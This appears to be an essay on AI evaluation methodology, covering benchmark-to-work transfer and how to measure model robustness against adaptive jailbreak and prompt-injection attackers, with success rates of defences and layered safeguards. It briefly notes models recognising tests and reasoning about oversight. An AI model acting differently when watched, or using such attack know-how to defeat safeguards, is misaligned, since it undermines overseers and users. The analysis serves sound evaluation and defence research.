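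Total scores can't show which items caused a shortfall. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing every answer with the exact prompt and settings, and its OpenEval archive already does this for 444 models. If a company has withdrawn a model, only that company can supply the model's answers for comparison with those of a newer one.

For tests of behaviour, the tester would have to repeat the comparison with evaluation awareness suppressed in both generations. If the newer models still misbehave less, the improvement doesn't depend on their recognising the test, at least to the extent that the suppression worked. The tester could also compare behaviour in ordinary use, since models rarely seem to think about oversight there. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about oversight in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. But serious misbehaviour may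 also be rare in ordinary use, so the tester might need a very large sample to see any difference between two generations.

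## Do gains on the test carry over to work outside it?

Companies buy AI agents to do work, so improvement on a test matters to them only if the agents also get better at that work. *Measurement to Meaning* gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Concluding that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra problems requires little further evidence, because the two kinds of problem share many techniques. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert requires far more, because expert reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems hardly test.

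The paper therefore recommends validating the claims drawn from scores instead of the scores themselves. A benchmark that fails to measure reasoning may still support a more modest claim, so a tester doesn't have to throw it away. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. The paper adds that validity matters legally, because Article 51 of the EU's AI Act names benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have extra duties. If the benchmarks don't track the risk, regulators will impose the duties on the wrong models.

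### From answers to work

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of such an argument as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions and I for the conclusion. Most of the effort goes into A. Getting from answers on a test to performance at work takes three inferences, each with its own assumptions:

| Inference | What it assumes | What can break it |
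|---|---|---|
| Generalization, from observed answers to the expected score | The items are a large random sample, independent of the model | A new system trained on the items |
| Conceptualization, from the expected score to ability | The items measure the intended ability in the same way for every system | A new system that passes them by other means |
| Extrapolation, from ability to performance in use | The work requires that ability in the way the test does | A change in the work |

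Generalization is ordinary statistics. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the observed error of model f on n items estimates its expected error on the whole population P of such items:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

More items make this estimate more precise, but they only provide information about P. A company cares about the tasks in its own business, which may be quite different from those in P.

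A tester can check how well scores predict a measured outcome, such as the share of a company's software faults that each system repairs, without settling what ability the test measures. But the prediction is based on past systems, and it can fail for a new one whose developer has trained it on tasks resembling the test.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a four-step procedure from educational testing. The tester states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions it needs, collects evidence for and against them, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. People who quote benchmark results often skip the last step. Suppose the intended conclusion is that an agent can replace a programmer for a day. If the evidence covers only self-contained tasks that a program can score, the narrowed conclusion is that the agent can complete a day-long task of that kind.

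### When the work itself changes

Construct drift is a change in the work that a test is supposed to represent. For example, a programmer's job may change from mostly writing code to mostly reviewing code that agents wrote. "Skill at software engineering" then means something different, even if the test hasn't changed.

Let $w_k(t)$ be the share of tasks of kind k in the work at time t, and $s_k$ the rate at which a system completes them. The share of the work that the system can do is

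$$U(t) = \sum_k w_k(t)\, s_k$$

Suppose an agent completes 90% of coding tasks and 30% of decisions about what to build. If coding makes up 70% of the staff's tasks, the agent can do 72% of them. The company then hands most of the coding to agents, and coding shrinks to 30% of what the staff still do. The same agent can now do only 48% of their tasks. If its successor completes 95% of coding tasks and is no better at the decisions, a coding test will show a gain of 5 points, yet the successor can do only 49.5% of the staff's tasks, well below the original 72%. (The agents may still be extremely valuable, since they are doing the coding that the staff used to do.)

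No statistic on the items can detect construct drift. The checks for leaks, information and differential item functioning all use the systems' answers, and the weights $w_k(t)$ don't appear in those answers. To detect the drift, someone has to sample the work again.

AI can itself cause the drift. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. One way to monitor this change is to sort agents' output by phase of research, as OpenAI did using six phases defined by Epoch AI, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total, which a test of coding would have missed.

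### Thirty-three times too long?

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He compares agents' time horizons on METR's tests with their time horizons inside AI companies. In November 2026 he put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. The horizons he extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, or about 8.8 and 6.2 hours.

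Naam estimated those two horizons, which METR did not measure, from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Later models are presumably better than Mythos Preview, so 15 is probably too low, but about half of the factor of 33 comes from extrapolation.

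METR's tests and OpenAI's September data also measure different things:

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's internal work |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Written in advance, mostly software | Whatever researchers give to agents |
| Human time | Timed attempts or expert estimates | Estimates |
| Human help | None | Common on long tasks |
| Success | Usually decided by a program | Decided by an AI classifier |
| Unclear outcomes | Rare by design | Left out |

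In September, more than half of the successful tasks of 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 40% of such tasks and half of those successes needed help, the unaided rate would be 20%, and the horizon would depend heavily on which rate the analyst used. OpenAI's later figures, from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), count unaided successes, so they are more like METR's and shouldn't be joined to the September series.

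Differences in how human times are estimated could explain much more of the gap. As Naam acknowledges, METR's task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the company's code, a task that METR would record as 160 minutes could appear in OpenAI's data as 16 minutes. In that extreme case, the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3.

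Real requests can also be impossible or too vague to fulfil, which has a large effect on the 80% horizon. If a tenth of requests are like this, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. That doubles the required odds of success, from 4:1 to 8:1. On METR's success curve with a steepness of 1, this halves the measured 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, no agent can reach 80%, however short the tasks are. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for such requests and for faulty tools, and reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

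According to Naam, the chart Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model is very similar to OpenAI's. But it covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing. The factor of 41 also needs the same checks on human help, task times and unclear outcomes.

On this evidence, an agent with an 8-hour horizon on a benchmark clearly can't be trusted with most 8-hour assignments inside an AI company. But the factor of 33 relies on an extrapolated test result and compares figures that use different tasks, definitions of success and ways of measuring time, so it doesn't measure how much worse agents perform at work than on the test.

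### Selection in the real-use data

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. OpenAI's main result is that unaided success on tasks of 2–4 hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the company warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

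A change in success can be split exactly into improvement on each kind of task and a shift in the mix:

$$\Delta s = \sum_k \bar{w}_k\,\Delta s_k + \sum_k \bar{s}_k\,\Delta w_k$$

Here $\bar{w}_k$ and $\bar{s}_k$ are the averages of the March and October values. Suppose monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the delegated tasks, the rest is coding, and agents' success rate rises from 60% to 79% on monitoring and from 15% to 25% on coding. Overall success then rises from 24% to 46.6%, close to OpenAI's actual figures. The agents' improvement accounts for 12.7 points of that 22.6-point rise, and the change in the mix of tasks accounts for the other 9.9.

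There is some reason to suspect a shift of this kind. OpenAI reported in September that use of its agents for monitoring training runs and for technical help had grown especially quickly. The agents also do best at these kinds of work, succeeding 79% and 72% of the time, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But the September report also found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. If tasks also got harder within each length band, the success rates would understate the improvement. Only a breakdown by kind and length of task could show which effect was larger.

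Leaving out unclear outcomes creates another selection effect. If an AI classifier can't judge 20% of the tasks and finds that agents succeeded at half of the others, the true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The tasks it can't judge are probably those without an obvious right answer. OpenAI's September data may therefore give too much weight to work that is easy to check, as METR's tests do.

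### Is the gap growing?

A large gap doesn't by itself mean that progress on tests fails to carry over. Suppose the horizon at work is always the test horizon divided by a constant k:

$$h_{\text{work}}(t) = \frac{h_{\text{test}}(t)}{k}$$

Both horizons then double equally often, and the horizon for work lags behind the horizon on the test by $D \log_2 k$, where D is the doubling time. With k = 33 and a doubling time of four months, the lag is about 20 months. If this is right, METR's graph is a good guide to the rate of progress, but the horizons on its vertical axis are k times too long for work outside the test.

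Naam rejects this reply, saying that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew dramatically more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check. The horizons below come from a METR-style success curve drawn through each month's two success rates, with each rate plotted at the logarithmic midpoint of its range of task lengths.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
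|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 133 min | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 18 months |

For comparison, iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling, those rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months. The 50% horizon at work has therefore grown nearly as fast as the test results imply, while the 80% horizon has grown far more slowly. If both trends continued, the 50% horizon would support the defenders of METR's graph and the 80% horizon would support Naam.

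The 80% result is very sensitive to small changes in the data, though. Success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, and the calculation extends that flatter curve down to tasks of 16 minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would drop from 18 months to less than 8, so slightly worse performance would make progress look more than twice as fast. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. Success rates for short tasks, measured in the same way every month, would be much better evidence of the 80% trend than success rates for longer tasks.

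If the 80% horizon at work doubles every 18 months, it would take more than seven years to grow 33-fold, compared with the 20 months implied by a shared trend.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR has long acknowledged that its tests leave out much of what makes work difficult. According to a list Witkin quotes from the original time-horizon paper, the tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource and rarely punish a mistake. Lee adds that people at work may not know which task needs doing, may have to change their goals halfway through and may disagree about whether the result is good.

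Newsroom America describes two judgment tasks from METR's November 2026 suite. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

How much the first result means depends on how many designs METR scored. If it scored 10, a model that produces a useful design a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing on all of them. With 60 designs, a complete failure would be strong evidence that the true rate is below 5%. It would also help to know how often the same staff judge human proposals useful when they don't know who wrote each one. A score of zero, like a saturated test, provides no information about the trend, because a model's designs could go from hopeless to nearly useful without a single success.

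Newsroom America's headline emphasizes that models lag on judgment, while the title Kinniment and colleagues gave METR's own report emphasizes rapid improvement. Both can be true, since models can improve quickly and still be bad at judgment. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had itself reported that agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, such as finding security flaws, but perform significantly worse on challenges that require strategic judgment. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attached a similar warning to its assessment of Anthropic, cautioning that the index behind the estimated speed-up covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

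The usual explanation is that developers can train models intensively on tasks with an automatic check. OpenAI's internal results fit this only partly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest reported rate is 25%, for writing the software that runs and serves models. A program can check fairly well whether such software works, while the quality of a written summary is largely a matter of opinion. If only ease of checking mattered, the order should be closer to the reverse. The tasks may differ in length, and an AI classifier may overrate fluent writing, so the comparison doesn't refute the explanation, but it is a reason to test each kind of work rather than infer performance from how easily the work can be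 checked.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Task success is not the same as useful output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, releases per unit of coding activity would have fallen by more than half, to about 46% of their previous level (1.3/2.8).

But this can happen even if AI is exactly as good at coding as the tests indicate. Suppose coding takes up a share c of the time needed for a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then grows by a factor of

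$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/2.8}$$

This equals 1.3 when c is about 0.36. A team that spends a bit over a third of its time coding would release 30% more software, even if none of the ability shown on the test were lost at work. The rest of its time goes to work such as deciding what to build, reviewing and fixing. But more coding activity may not mean faster coding, since someone may later delete some of the code. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages whether the other work is holding back releases or some of the extra coding is wasted.

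The 30% rise in releases is a much better guide to AI's value to a business than the 180% figure, but a coding test can't predict it without a measure of the other work that goes into a release. The small rise in releases is weak evidence against the tests if the claim is about coding ability.

Surveys of users don't settle whether the gains carry over either. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This suggests that the gains are useful to them, but doesn't show how much more research they complete. METR treated Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

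### Data that would decide between them

The most useful data would come from having the same systems attempt both real tasks and test versions of them. A company could draw a random sample of its researchers' tasks before anyone decides whether an agent should do them. A tester would then write a self-contained version of each task with an automatic check. An old model and a new model would attempt both versions without help. Human reviewers who didn't know which model did the work would judge the results on the real tasks, including those that a classifier would call unclear. People who know the company's code and people who don't would each estimate how long the tasks take, with timed attempts on a subset.

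With θ for the ability of model m and b for the difficulty of task i, a simple model of the results is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} = \theta_m - b_i - r\,(\delta + \kappa g)$$

r is 1 for the real version and 0 for the test version, and g is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one. δ is the gap in level between the two versions for the old model, and κ is how much that gap grows with the new model. If κ is zero, gains on the test carry over fully, however large δ is. If κ is clearly positive, Naam is right that the gap between the test and the work is growing.

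Suppose the old model passes 50% of the test versions and 30% of the real ones, and the new model passes 80% of the test versions. If the whole gain, measured in log-odds, carries over, the new model should pass 63% of the real tasks. If it passes only 45%, slightly less than half of the gain has carried over. With 200 tasks, that shortfall would be about 2.4 standard errors, even without the extra precision from pairing, so a large company could run a useful study in a few weeks.

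A tester could detect construct drift by sampling work again half a year later. If the old model, with its weights and harness unchanged, does worse on October's tasks than on March's, the work has become harder for it. To run the new model on March's tasks or repeat the old model's attempts, the tester would need to save the code and data that each task started from. OpenAI and Google already record what their agents do, and unlike outsiders, they can keep their old models running. They would mainly have to stop relying on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

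## Measuring robustness against attackers who adapt to the defence

Attackers design their attacks to make a particular system fail, whereas the tasks in the previous sections may be hard but don't target any one system. An average score over known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well a safeguard will hold up. Most models of changing ability don't help here, because they don't account for strategic change.

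### The worst case as a definition

Security researchers usually define robustness by the worst case. Let A be the set of attacks that the rules of the test permit, and Risk(f, a) the probability that attack a makes system f fail. Then

$$R(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in A} \text{Risk}(f, a)$$

where sup means the highest value over the set. Suppose three permitted attacks succeed 1%, 2% and 60% of the time. They fail 79% of the time on average, but the system's robustness is only 40%, because an attacker who knows about the third attack has no reason to use the others. The main advantage of this definition is that the tester doesn't have to guess which attacks people will use.

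An attacker may also choose a different attack for each case. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, allow for this by taking the highest value separately for each case x and then averaging:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sup_{a \in A} \ell\big(f, a(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. If one attack works on half of the cases and another works on the other half, each has a risk of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each case always succeeds.

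A tester can run only some of the attacks in A, so the measured risk $\hat{L}$ can't exceed the true risk L, apart from sampling error. Every finite test therefore gives a lower bound on risk and an upper bound on robustness. Uesato and colleagues call the difference, L − $\hat{L}$, the system's obscurity to the attacker used in the test. A better attacker can reduce the obscurity and so raise the measured risk of a system that hasn't changed.

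They found large differences of this kind in image classifiers, where attackers could make only small changes to the pixels. One defended classifier kept 75% accuracy under the type of attack its designers had used, but 0% under a stronger one. Another fell from 75% to below 10%. A third, which had been trained on attacks optimised against it, stayed at about 47%. The original tests alone would have ranked this third classifier well below the other two.

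### How many attempts the attacker gets

A success rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 100 attempts and about 86% after 1,000. Even if 500 test attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.6%. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

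The formula can be badly wrong if harmful requests differ in how easily they succeed. Let p now vary between requests. The average success after k attempts per request satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] \le 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k$$

because the curve flattens as p rises. Suppose 1% of requests succeed on 20% of attempts and the others never do. The average rate is again 0.2%, but 1,000 attempts per request break only 1% of the requests instead of 86%.

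In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful requests at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's wording. The average success rate for a single attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the way success rates were spread across the requests changed greatly. This affects whether repeating a failed request can help an attacker, because without randomness a request either works every time or never works.

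Attempts are also not independent when attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula implies. Later attempts can instead be less likely to succeed if they are near copies of earlier ones or if the provider suspends the attacker's account.

A published success rate should therefore come with a threat model. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, the threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker may have, and the conditions of the attack, such as its budget and access to the system. They liken comparing mismatched attack results to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another, a mismatch that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

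### Fixed lists of attacks

Researchers learned about the weakness of fixed tests from image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing a defence. Designers responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the particular defence. The share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

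A defence can fail even after it has been tested against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, although almost all had already faced adaptive attacks. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The designers accepted the new result in every case but one, in which nobody replied. Readers therefore need to know how hard the tester tried to break a defence, not just that the attack was called adaptive.

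Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise with 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which text from a third party, such as an email, makes an AI agent act against its user's wishes. The researchers used three kinds of attack. An automated search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. A language model that improved through reinforcement learning had 32 sessions of five attempts per case. Finally, more than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

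The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, while most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. For prompt injection, the table gives the share of 80 scenarios in which an attack succeeded within its budget.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
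| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

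On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any of the defences had any effect. On Gemini, the same attack made PIGuard and MELON look perfect.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting, such as Spotlighting, add no robustness. The results for Gemini fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. This difference is more than three standard errors if the scenarios are treated as independent. It may still be due to chance, because the search for attacks varies a lot between runs and was run only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

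Evaluators also have to weigh robustness against usefulness, since an agent that did nothing would resist every attack. On Gemini, adaptive attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard, but PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

### Three Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested successive Anthropic models with static and adaptive attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests. Another language model acted as the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

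| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises, per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, when the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, when the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

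The newest model is the least robust in the headline comparison of 5.76%, 2.72% and 8.19%. These figures combine the adaptive search with a persuasion method that gets one try and no feedback. In the adaptive search alone, Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Opus 4.8.

The gap between static and adaptive attacks is smaller than the table suggests, because the two tests count attempts differently. The static test made six attempts per request, one for each disguise, while each attempt in the tree search is a whole search with several prompts. The 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 came from at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%, while the adaptive search succeeded on 8.5%. Adaptation therefore made the attacks at least eight times as effective per request, whereas the raw rates differ by a factor of 50.

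Franco also separates robustness from the refusal rate. The success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful reply}) = P(\text{reply}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{reply})$$

In the tree search, the published rates imply that Opus 4.8 replied to about 84% of attempts and Fable 5 to about 52%. The search succeeded in 10.1% of the cases where Opus 4.8 replied and 9.7% of those where Fable 5 did, so most of Fable 5's advantage came from replying less often. Under persuasion, the attack's success rate differs greatly between the models even when they reply, so refusals to reply can't explain that gap.

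This separation is imperfect because it counts any text as a reply, including a written refusal. The models also replied to different sets of requests, so one of them may have replied to easier targets on average. Refusing is also part of the defence, so the unconditional rates are the better measure of how often attacks produce harm, and the conditional rates help to explain them. A different test measures the drawback of refusing, by checking how often the model turns away harmless requests.

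The decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than it appears, because Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both methods about equally, yet attack success rose far more for persuasion than for tree search. This argument isn't convincing, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes its only draft, so a better writer might gain most there. He argues more convincingly that a stronger attacker alone wouldn't have caused tree-search success on child-safety requests to fall from 10.2% to 5.5%. He hasn't run the new attacker on Fable 5, which would settle the matter.

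The ranking depends partly on the judges. If one vote out of five were enough, Opus 4.8 would be slightly less robust than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 ranks first at every threshold.

### Safeguards that fail together

Companies often put several safeguards around a model in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, and their failures have a correlation of ρ. The share that gets past both is

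$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

where s is the standard deviation of a safeguard's results, counting 1 for an attack it lets through and 0 for one it stops.

If two safeguards each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. That rises to 5.5% if their failures have a correlation of 0.5, and if the correlation is 1, the second safeguard adds nothing.

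Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three experiments that measure different things. Researchers can attack each safeguard separately and check whether the same harmful requests get through both. They can give both safeguards identical prompts, which is the case the formula describes. Or they can attack the assembled system, which is what a real attacker faces. The results of one experiment don't determine the results of the others, because a prompt that gets past one safeguard may fail against the next.

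They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with 100 harmful requests. Their main attack succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard. Five of the safeguards made no detectable difference, and one lowered the rate to 65%. The seventh, a guard model (a separate model that classifies prompts and replies), lowered it to 3%.

When the researchers attacked the safeguards separately, pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Two independent runs of the attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise. Much of the correlation arises because some requests are easier to get through than others, whatever the defence. The experiment therefore couldn't attribute the common failures to the safeguards themselves, but it didn't show that the safeguards fail independently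 either.

Combining the rates measured separately for each safeguard underestimated how often attacks succeeded against the assembled system, in every comparison precise enough to tell. It also gave an estimate that the system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, when the measured rate was 83%. A company therefore has to test its safeguards together.

The strength of a single safeguard also depended on the type of attack. A second type, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. A budget stated only as a number of queries is therefore incomplete, because one type of attack can succeed more often than another that uses many more queries.

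Voting among several models raises the same problem. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked AI judges and found that a committee of seven cut the attack success rate from 73.8%, for the weakest judge alone, to 19.3%. The gain came from adding different models, because if seven judges each failed independently 73.8% of the time, a majority would fail about 92% of the time. An attacker who adapts to the whole committee could still look for a weakness that most of the judges share.

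### Unlimited attackers and skilled testers

A worst-case score may be useless if the attacker has no limits. When attackers can use any text and any amount of computing, nearly every current model may fail and score zero for robustness. Such a test can't rank systems any better than a saturated benchmark can. Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A company choosing between two breakable defences also needs to know which is harder to break.

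The natural reply is to limit the cost. If c(a) is the cost of an attack and B the attacker's budget, the tester can report

$$R_B(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in A,\; c(a) \le B} \text{Risk}(f, a)$$

for several values of B. The curve can only fall as the budget grows, and a good defence delays the fall. When the automated search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, it took a median of 58 queries without a defence and 110 with MELON. On Gemini, Spotlighting raised the median only from 13 to 14. (These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the extra work.) A single search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so an attacker with a larger budget would probably gain more from running several searches in parallel than from prolonging one.

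An attacker's skill is harder to quantify. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But hundreds of people may have tried a scenario that the search attempted only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hired one of those two to test its system would have overestimated the system's safety.

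Average rates from a crowd of attackers are even harder to interpret. On one version of Gemini, only 0.4% of submissions got past MELON, but that still means at least one attacker succeeded. On another version, 29% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% with it. This difference more likely reflects who took part and how often they submitted than the defence making attacks easier.

A confirmed success proves that the system can fail, whoever found it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester lacked the skill to break it. Testers can partly check this by running the same attacker on an undefended system. If the attacker can't break that either, as with the static attack on GPT-5 Mini, its failure against a defence is not evidence that the defence works.

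A tester can compare releases by running the same attacker on the old and new systems. But developers can train their systems against a fixed attacker, and its results then become less and less informative about other attackers. Reusing anchor items involves the same trade-off, because it keeps scores comparable but exposes the items. A sensible programme would use a fixed attacker to measure change and an open-ended search, with the best people and tools available, to estimate the current worst case.

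### What a proof can guarantee

A proof can limit risk from above, where testing only limits it from below. If U is a proved upper limit,

$$\hat{L} \le L \le U$$

and the true risk lies between the best attack found so far and the proof. No attacker can raise the risk above U, whatever their skill or budget, so long as the proof's assumptions hold.

Those assumptions tend to be narrow. For image classifiers, a certificate typically guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes how Ghiasi and colleagues beat such certified defences with changes that exceeded the size limit but that people still couldn't see. The theorem remained true, but it covered only the size of a change, and users cared about whether the change was visible. Maloyan proves a similar limit for systems that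 choose between fixed answers. If small changes to the input leave 95% of decisions intact, attacks confined to such changes can succeed at most 5% of the time. The limit doesn't cover an attack that rewrites the whole request.

Designers can get a broader guarantee by taking the decision away from the model. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, gives every input a trust level according to its source, such as the operator, the user or a web page. Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels, and ordinary program code permits an action only if the inputs controlling it have a high enough level:

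$$\min_i\, \text{trust}(x_i) \ge \text{threshold}$$

There are only a few levels, so Shkolnikov can check every combination, and a minimum can't rise however many steps the agent takes. Therefore, no wording on a web page can authorise an action, even if it completely fools the model.

The proof assumes that the operator labels each source correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code that checks the labels or carries out the actions. It covers only actions, so a malicious page can still corrupt the text of an answer. Shkolnikov therefore has to measure how well the system protects that text. The system resisted 94% of attacks in a one-shot test and 87% under adaptive testing, so the measured failure rate about doubled, from 6% to 13%. A better attacker could raise this rate further without affecting the guarantee about actions.

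Such guarantees can also limit what an agent can do. Some defences make an agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text. That prevents the text from changing the plan, but the agent then can't choose its next step based on an email it has just opened. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The attack success rates above 90% that they report therefore don't apply to these defences. They suggest that a proper test would use scenarios where the plan doesn't depend entirely on untrusted text.

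## Measuring robustness when the mix of attacks changes over time

A company that runs a chatbot may face many careless attackers for every skilled one. A worst-case score measures what the skilled one can do. To decide how many people to hire for handling incidents, or which of two imperfect defences to buy, the company also needs to know the expected loss from the attacks it will face. That loss depends on the threat distribution, which is the mix of attacks and how often each occurs.

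Let $q_k$ be the share of attacks of type k and $r_k$ the rate at which they succeed. The expected loss per attack is

$$L(q) = \sum_k q_k\, r_k$$

Suppose one type of attack succeeds 1% of the time and another 40%. If 95% of attacks are of the weaker type, the overall success rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%. If the mix moves to 50/50, the overall rate rises to 20.5%, about seven times as high, although the defence has not changed. The worst-case success rate is 40% under both mixes.

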